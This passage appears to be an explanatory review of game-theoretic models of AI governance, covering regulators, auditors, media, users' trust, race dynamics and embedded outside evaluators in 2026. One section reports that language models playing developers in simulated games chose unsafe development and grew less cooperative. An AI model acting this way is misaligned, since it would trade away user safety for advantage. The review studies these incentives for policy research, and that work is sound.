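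Conditional trust can also emerge when regulators are bad. Conditional users don't adopt AI in that situation, so they do no worse than users who reject it outright, and their numbers can grow by chance. Once there are enough of them, a regulator that starts to enforce gains funding that its rivals don't get. If developers comply, a regulator gains overall by enforcing once more than one in eight users are conditional, a threshold equal to the ratio of c_R to b_R.

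If enforcement costs 5, regulators lose money by enforcing even when every user adopts, because their funding is only 4. They therefore don't enforce, and conditional users don't adopt. When unsafe AI is still mildly useful, adoption is then lower than it would be with less careful users. At ε = 0.2, for example, users who adopted anyway would each gain 0.8, while conditional users get nothing. Whether this missed gain is a real loss depends on harm to other people, which the model doesn't count.

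Adding a reward to conditional trust helps a little when enforcement is this expensive. With a reward above 1.5, regulators gain by enforcing against unsafe developers, but they still lose 1 once developers comply, so the cycle returns. If ε is negative as well, trust, enforcement and safety never appear.

Alalawi and colleagues think evaluating the most advanced AI could plausibly be expensive, because evaluators compete with developers for computing hardware and skilled staff. They recommend that governments build their own testing capacity and subsidise promising evaluators. They also propose a register showing which evaluation belongs to which AI system, to help users know whom to believe. Evaluators could publish their test plans in advance, making it easier to see how thoroughly they had looked for dangers.

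The main weakness of this result is that users in the conditional version can only reject AI or trust it conditionally, and can't adopt it without checking the regulator's reputation. If they could, blind adopters would do just as well as conditional ones while all regulators enforced, and better if checking a reputation took any effort. Blind trust could then spread until fewer than one user in eight was checking reputations, and regulators would no longer benefit from enforcing.

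### Users who check less often

Later work by several of the same researchers adds both missing features: users can adopt a system without checking it, and checking reduces a user's payoff. *Trust as Monitoring* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), the current version of *Trust or Check?*, also changes the definition of trust from adopting a system, as in the earlier model, to checking it less often. For example, a user who trusts a system might stop verifying a chatbot's answers or looking up a system's audit results.

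A user and a developer meet for 10 rounds. The developer is either safe throughout or unsafe throughout, and the user follows one of five strategies:

- Always adopt, and never check.
- Never adopt.
- Tit for tat: adopt in the first round, check every round, and continue only if the last round was safe.
- Trust after good experience: play tit for tat until the system has been safe three times in a row, then check only a quarter of the time. If a check finds unsafe behaviour, return to tit for tat.
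- Distrust after bad experience: play tit for tat until the system has been unsafe three times in a row, then stay away and check only a quarter of the time. If a check finds safe behaviour, return to tit for tat.

Regulators are no longer players in this model. An unsafe developer incurs a fixed penalty whenever a user adopts its system, so the model assumes the enforcement that was hard to obtain in the previous one.

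Bashir and colleagues identify three simple long-run outcomes. If unsafe AI harms its users, developers can end up building unsafe AI that nobody adopts. If unsafe AI is still useful and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety, everyone can end up adopting unsafe AI. The desirable outcome, in which developers build safe AI and everyone adopts it without checking, is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, because when nobody checks, only the penalty keeps developers from building unsafe AI.

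The cost of checking doesn't appear in these conditions, but it strongly affects how strategies change over time. One set of simulations started with equal numbers of every strategy and set the penalty at 0.1 and the cost of safety at 0.5, so the penalty alone was far too weak. With a low checking cost, distrust after a bad experience became the most common strategy and developers moved to full safety. At a checking cost of 0.5 per round, behaviour cycled: users stopped checking when developers were safe, developers then cut corners, and wary users became more common again. At a cost of 1, most users adopted blindly at first, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

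A small number of tit-for-tat users can have a large effect because they stop buying after one bad round. An unsafe developer facing such a user makes a sale in only one round out of 10, so it averages 0.39 per round, while a safe developer makes 3.5. Against a user who adopts blindly, the unsafe developer makes 3.9. By these payoffs, safety is the better choice for developers if at least about 11% of users play tit-for-tat and the rest adopt blindly.

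That 11% is hard to keep. When all developers are safe, checking every round lowers a user's payoff and brings no benefit. A user who trusts after good experience loses a little under half as much, but still more than a user who adopts blindly. So if checking lowers payoffs at all, the safe result with a penalty of 0.1 isn't strictly stable. If it lowers them only slightly, blind adoption has so little advantage that safety can last a long time, especially if some users experiment.

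Bashir and colleagues tested this with simulated users and developers who learn by trial and error instead of copying others. At a checking cost of 1, where safety had collapsed in the copying model, enough users kept checking occasionally to keep developers behaving safely. Safety weakened at a cost of 1.5 and disappeared at 2. When the learners experimented ten times as often, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. When they learned quickly and rarely experimented, safety disappeared at a cost of 1. The checking cost at which safety disappears therefore depends on how people learn, and the model can't supply a figure for real users.

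The paper recommends making checking easier, through standard documentation, accessible audits and independent evaluations, and setting penalties higher than what developers save by skipping safety work. Each measure can partly replace the other, which is useful if penalties are politically difficult. But developers in the model can't change their behaviour during the 10 rounds. A real company could behave well until its users relaxed and then cut corners, so occasional checks would probably have to continue longer than the simulations suggest.

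### The media as a soft regulator

Most users can't check for themselves whether an AI system is safe or a regulator is diligent. In the media papers, Di Stefano and his co-authors examine whether journalists and other commentators could do this checking for them, and who would pay for it.

Balabanova and colleagues add commentators as a fourth population alongside users, developers and regulators. A commentator can pay c_I to investigate, in which case its recommendation is always correct. If it doesn't investigate, its recommendation is wrong with probability p_w, which the examples set at one half. A correct recommendation brings a reputational benefit b_I, and a wrong one costs c_w. Users either follow the recommendation or reject AI. When all users follow it, investigating pays if

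c_I < p_w(b_I + c_w).

With a reputational cost of 1 for being wrong, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile for any positive b_I, but one that costs 5 is worthwhile only if b_I is above 9. In the simulations, accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased when little reputation was at stake.

In one version of the model, commentators investigate developers. Good reporting steers users away from unsafe systems, so an unsafe developer loses its sales. This is enough to make developers act safely whenever a sale is worth more to them than avoiding the safety work (4 against 0.5 in the example). Regulators stop enforcing, but safety doesn't depend on them. The researchers call this "soft" regulation.

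In the other version, commentators investigate regulators, and users adopt only when the regulator is doing its job. These investigations supply the reputations that conditional trust requires, but more conditions have to hold. Reporting must be affordable, the regulator's funding must exceed the cost of enforcement, and the penalty for developers must exceed the cost of safety. If enforcement costs 5 and funding is 4, accurate reporting on regulators can't make them enforce. Investigating developers directly is more robust within the model, provided that journalists can find out as much about a developer as about a regulator.

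The safe outcome is stable here because commentators build their reputation by being right, including about safe developers. Real media may earn more from exposing a scandal than from reporting that a company is behaving well. If so, commentators, like regulators funded by bounties, have less incentive to investigate as developers become safer. The coin-flip assumption raises a similar problem. Once every developer is safe, a commentator who recommends them all without investigating is always right, and so has nothing to gain from investigating.

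In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) remove the government regulator and let users pay for information. Users can follow good media, which charge a fee and judge a developer correctly with probability q, usually 0.9. They can also follow free media that are no better than a coin toss, adopt everything, or adopt nothing. The paper gives cases in which publicity changed a company's behaviour. After a Google search feature suggested putting glue on pizza in 2024, reports spread widely and Google adjusted the feature. Apple apologised and let users opt in to reviews of their Siri recordings after the Guardian reported that contractors had been listening to them.

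In the simulations, good media could sustain safe development and adoption without official enforcement. A user gained 0.4 from a safe system and lost 0.8 from an unsafe one, and a developer earned 0.4 from a sale. With these payoffs, cooperation broke down when safety work cost more than about 0.25 or when the fee for good media rose above about 0.35. As either cost rose, reporting had to be more accurate to sustain cooperation.

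Even within those limits, safety rose and fell. Once good media had driven out unsafe developers, users stopped paying for the media and adopted everything. Unsafe developers then returned, which made good media worth paying for again. With a fee of 0.05, the payoffs imply that users who pay for good media do better than those who adopt everything only while fewer than about 88% of developers are safe. This helps explain why the safe outcome is more stable in the model by Balabanova and colleagues, where users can't adopt without a recommendation.

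The cycle can also fail to start. In one example, populations kept cycling if half of developers were safe at the start, but ended with only unsafe developers and no adoption if 45% were. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran the model from more than a million starting points, and 38.6% led to this collapse. Average cooperation across all starting points was 0.54, but this overstates how well users fare because it counts adopting unsafe AI as cooperation by the user. In a separate simulation with 100 users and 50 developers who sometimes tried new strategies at random, populations that started in the collapsed state consistently escaped it.

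Both media models leave out bias. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues note that some outlets are too enthusiastic about AI and others too critical, and that biased coverage may be more profitable. Their users also follow only one source at a time, so they never face conflicting reports. More fundamentally, the mechanism relies on customers wanting to protect themselves, so it gives them no reason to reject a product that serves them well but harms someone else, such as a system trained on other people's work without permission.

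## How far the models apply to real AI governance

No published critique seems to single out Di Stefano's AI papers. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) summarises this line of modelling, including the work on auditors' pay and users' trust, then applies the same method to a different question without disputing the earlier results. The main objections apply to any model of this kind, and the modellers raise several themselves.

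### Do AI companies learn by copying?

The auditing model has 50 developers that imitate whichever rivals do better. In reality, only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, and they employ people to think ahead. In a footnote to the preprint of *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han concede that large companies may be more rational and forward-looking than small ones, and so less likely to learn by imitation. They still call their method "a useful first approximation". They argue that companies and auditors know so little about new technology that they will experiment and copy what works, and that even a few leading companies compete across many applications. Their main results assume that a player is at least 90% likely to adopt a strategy that earns one standard deviation more than its own. Changing this figure to 75% or 95% made little difference to the results.

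The paper's algebra provides a better defence. An auditor that could predict how developers would respond would reject a bounty, because good auditing would leave it nobody to catch, so the case against bounties doesn't depend on copying. If the vigilant payment were large enough, such an auditor would always choose quality wherever quality deterred unsafe development. The simulated auditors do worse because they drift into complacency, a prediction that depends on how they learn.

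At the highest risks in the dilemma zone, copying leads a large population of developers to the unsafe outcome, even though developers in a safe group aren't tempted to cut corners. Three or four laboratories that talk to each other could avoid this just by agreeing to be safe. At lower risks in the zone, somebody would have to enforce the agreement, even if the laboratories were fully rational.

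Models in which players choose their strategies give similar grounds for worry. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman let each team choose how much safety to give up, based on what it knows about its own and its rivals' capabilities. Extra teams, greater hostility between them and, more surprisingly, better information about capabilities can each make a disaster more likely. Robert Trager and his co-authors have since studied information and uncertainty in technology races between states. Han's race model can't capture these effects of information because its strategies are fixed. The effects matter for policy because transparency about safety practices might calm a race, while transparency about progress might intensify it.

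The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff raised a more basic problem in a 2011 article on evolutionary game theory and interpersonal comparisons. If people copy whoever does better, one person's payoff must be comparable with another's. Company profits are easy to compare, so the objection matters little for the models of developers. It is more serious for users, whose payoffs combine convenience, harm and the effort of checking. The economist Robert Sugden had complained in *The evolutionary turn in game theory* (2001) that economists adopted evolutionary models without enough study of how people learn. The work on users who check less often supports his complaint, since the checking cost at which safety disappeared depended on the learning rule.

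### Risks and speeds that nobody has measured

The models need values for disaster risk, speed advantage and detection rate, and nobody has measured any of these for advanced AI. The preprint of *Both eyes open* connects this problem to the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments know little about a technology's effects until it is entrenched and hard to control.

The models' advice can reverse when the assumed speed advantage changes, as in the hypothetical misinformation example, so a policymaker who doesn't know the actual speed advantage can't tell which recommendation applies.

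Bova and his co-authors admit that they don't know what detection rate a market of auditors would achieve or whether a government could change it. They suggest estimating the rate from the reliability of current audits in related sectors. But if auditors miss problems because new systems fail in ways that nobody anticipated, higher pay may not raise it much. They also leave open whether a government would notice that its scheme was working badly in time to correct it.

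The models are more useful for comparing incentives than for deciding how strict regulation should be, because bounties of any size fail when developers adapt to their auditor.

### Choices the models leave out

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, the companion paper to the trust models, acknowledges that companies may relocate to escape burdensome rules and that regulatory agencies compete with each other. Relocation would weaken the threat of a penalty. The paper also notes that compliance could attract customers, which would strengthen the incentive to comply by lowering the net cost of safety.

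Rivalry between states is a larger omission. The auditing model has one government, which can force every developer to accept an auditor and has no foreign competitor. A real government might hesitate to slow its own companies if it expected another country's companies to overtake them. Real companies can also lobby to change the rules, which developers in the model cannot do.

The race model also assumes that safety work slows developers down, but Bova and his co-authors note that researchers disagree about whether safety can be separated from capability. The model's results depend heavily on this assumption because even a tiny lead wins the whole prize. With a speed advantage of 1.01, the dilemma zone covers disaster risks from 0.01 to 0.67. With no speed advantage, safe and unsafe developers tie and the dilemma essentially disappears. Some safety work, such as making a system follow instructions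 reliably, may improve the product, while a long test before release may only delay it, so using a single number for the effect of both on speed could be misleading.

### Does talk of a race make things worse?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race can be dangerous even if no race is under way, because it encourages haste and discourages cooperation. A model in which the first finisher takes the whole prize will produce racing whether or not the real industry works that way.

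Fernández Domingos and Han cite this argument, describe their own race as "idealised" and recommend reducing competitive pressure. Their reply is reasonable on policy, but it doesn't show that the race describes AI development well. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the trust and media models, because they contain no race.

The basic race model only partly fits recent events. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leaders of the main AI companies called in September 2026 for pacing the frontier of AI development, with outside evaluators working inside the companies as a first step. Their call looks more like Han's model of voluntary commitments, in which developers pledge to be safe if others do. In that model, developers keep their pledges only if someone punishes those who break them.

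### People playing the race for money

Fernández Domingos and Han tested the race on 471 people recruited online. Their main analysis covers 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing for "technological supremacy" and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who went further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

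Only a winner who had played unsafe could lose everything earned in the game. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These payoffs allow a direct test of the race model. On average, two players who are always safe earn 59 points each, and two who are always unsafe earn 68 before the risk is taken into account. A safe player facing an unsafe one earns 5.4, while the unsafe player earns 121.6 before risk. Always playing safe is therefore risk-dominant when

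59 + 5.4 > (1 − p_r) × (121.6 + 68),

or when the maximum risk is above about 66%. If people behaved like the players in the model, unsafe play would be common at 60% and rare at 90%.

Participants played unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that higher risk would make people play more safely, but the data didn't support it. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, didn't predict unsafe play either.

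The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that the first participants weren't behaving as the model predicted. This group played unsafe 64.0% of the time, more often than the 60% group, though one figure caption in the paper reverses this difference. But South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group, and the effect of risk was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

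The paper's main claims come from exploratory analyses. The best predictor of unsafe play was whether the opponent had just played unsafe. For a participant who had just played safe in a roughly level race, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. In the preregistered type of regression, with a separate baseline for each pair, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from pairs that were inclined to play unsafe throughout.

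The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe play is also mixed. When both players had just played safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe play, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full regressions. Among participants who had just played unsafe, the coefficients imply that a larger lead went with slightly more unsafe play.

Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model with four strategies. Players could always play safe, always play unsafe, or start with either move and then copy the opponent's last one. Their model shows that adding one plausible strategy can undo a safe outcome. Always playing safe was never stable, because a player who starts unsafe and then copies a safe opponent keeps a half-step lead and wins the whole prize. In a nine-round game, that player has only a 10% chance of losing the prize, even when the maximum risk is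 90%.

With strong copying, the four-strategy model still predicts almost no unsafe play at 90%. To match the participants' behaviour, the researchers had to make copying very weak and random experimentation frequent. At the best-fitting setting, a strategy that earns 10 points more than a player's own has only about a 52% chance of being copied when the two are compared. A noisy version of the model can therefore fit the data after the fact, but this doesn't confirm the sharp thresholds that the policy arguments rely on.

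The experiment has no auditors, regulators or users, so it can't test the advice on bounties or conditional trust. It also can't show how real laboratories behave, because its participants spend 20 minutes risking a £2 prize and have no investors or customers, and a disaster in the game harms no one else.

### Language models as players

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* put language models in the roles of user, developer and regulator. The researchers used FAIRGAME, a program that turns a table of payoffs into written instructions, gives them to language models and records the models' choices. They tested two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large. In each game, the same model played all three roles for either one round or ten, and the players did not communicate.

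GPT-4o played users, regulators and developers in a game with payoffs from the trust model by Alalawi and colleagues. When users couldn't see the regulator's reputation, the trust model's equations mostly predicted that users would adopt unsafe AI and regulators would do nothing. When GPT-4o played the roles, users usually refused to adopt the AI, regulators often enforced the rules, and developers were sometimes safe and sometimes not.

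Conditional trust had opposite effects on the two models in single-round games. With GPT-4o, it increased adoption, compliance and enforcement, even when enforcement cost more than the regulator's funding. With Mistral Large, it led users to reject AI, developers to act unsafely and regulators not to enforce, even when enforcement was cheap and the equations predicted a safe outcome.

Payoffs alone can't explain how Mistral Large plays the user role, since conditional trust earns at least as much as rejection when unsafe AI is still mildly useful. The researchers hypothesize that the models may have learned distrust of companies and institutions from their training data.

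Giving the players personalities, such as a risk-averse user or a strict regulator, made GPT-4o and Mistral Large behave more alike. With both models, in most cases, users then did not adopt AI, developers built it unsafely and regulators did not enforce the rules, under conditions where the equations had favoured safety. Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o became less cooperative, while those played by Mistral Large became less cooperative at first and then recovered.

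These results are a reason not to let language models design or run regulation, and the researchers warn against automating it. The results provide little evidence about whether conditional trust would work among people. The equations' predictions assume that players copy successful players over many generations, which the language models didn't do, and the language models' answers depended heavily on which model played. If their answers differ from the predictions, the cause might be a real feature of human institutions, a quirk of training or a misreading of the payoffs, and the experiment can't show which.

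### Outside evaluators in late 2026

In the auditing model, auditors are compulsory, the government pays them but they can lose that pay, and developers that get caught face penalties. The agreements that AI companies made with evaluators in autumn 2026 differ on all three points.

The companies entered these agreements voluntarily. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving staff from METR, the non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November. The US House bill on licensed verifiers is closer to the model, because it would make auditing compulsory for the largest developers.

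Anthropic pays at least one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's stated criteria also bar evaluators from holding equity in the company they assess, which removes one conflict of interest but not the company's incentive to hire a lenient evaluator.

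Companies also keep some control over what evaluators publish. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. Competition between developers thus limited what the public could learn about one of them. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and describe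 in general terms what was missing.

These terms are still better than some earlier ones. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that, under the November pilot, six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly describe the limits placed on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations.

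The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the pilot fell short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. Unlike in the model of voluntary commitments, the main consequence of breaking such a pledge seems to be criticism.

Evaluators also seem to face no financial penalty for missing a failure, so their pay resembles the flat payment in the auditing model, which gave auditors no reason to invest in quality. Their reputation could suffer, but only if someone else discovers the failure and can show that they should have found it. Having several evaluators assess one company could help, although they can't catch each other's mistakes if they examine different things.

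That conclusion assumes that good auditing is less profitable than poor auditing. *Both eyes open* acknowledges that the opposite could be true, because companies might pay more for a prestigious auditor whose approval helped them win users' trust. A non-profit auditor may also care about finding dangers for reasons other than money. If so, the vigilant incentive might be unnecessary for today's specialist evaluators, but might become important if auditing grew into an ordinary business.

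Developers don't seem to face any automatic penalty for a bad finding either. Apollo Research warns that evaluations inside companies may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. In the auditing model, a developer that is caught but not slowed down has no more reason to be safe than one that escapes detection. Today's evaluators rely mainly on publicity and persuasion, so they resemble the commentators in the media models more than the auditors in *Both eyes open*, and their influence depends on how users respond.
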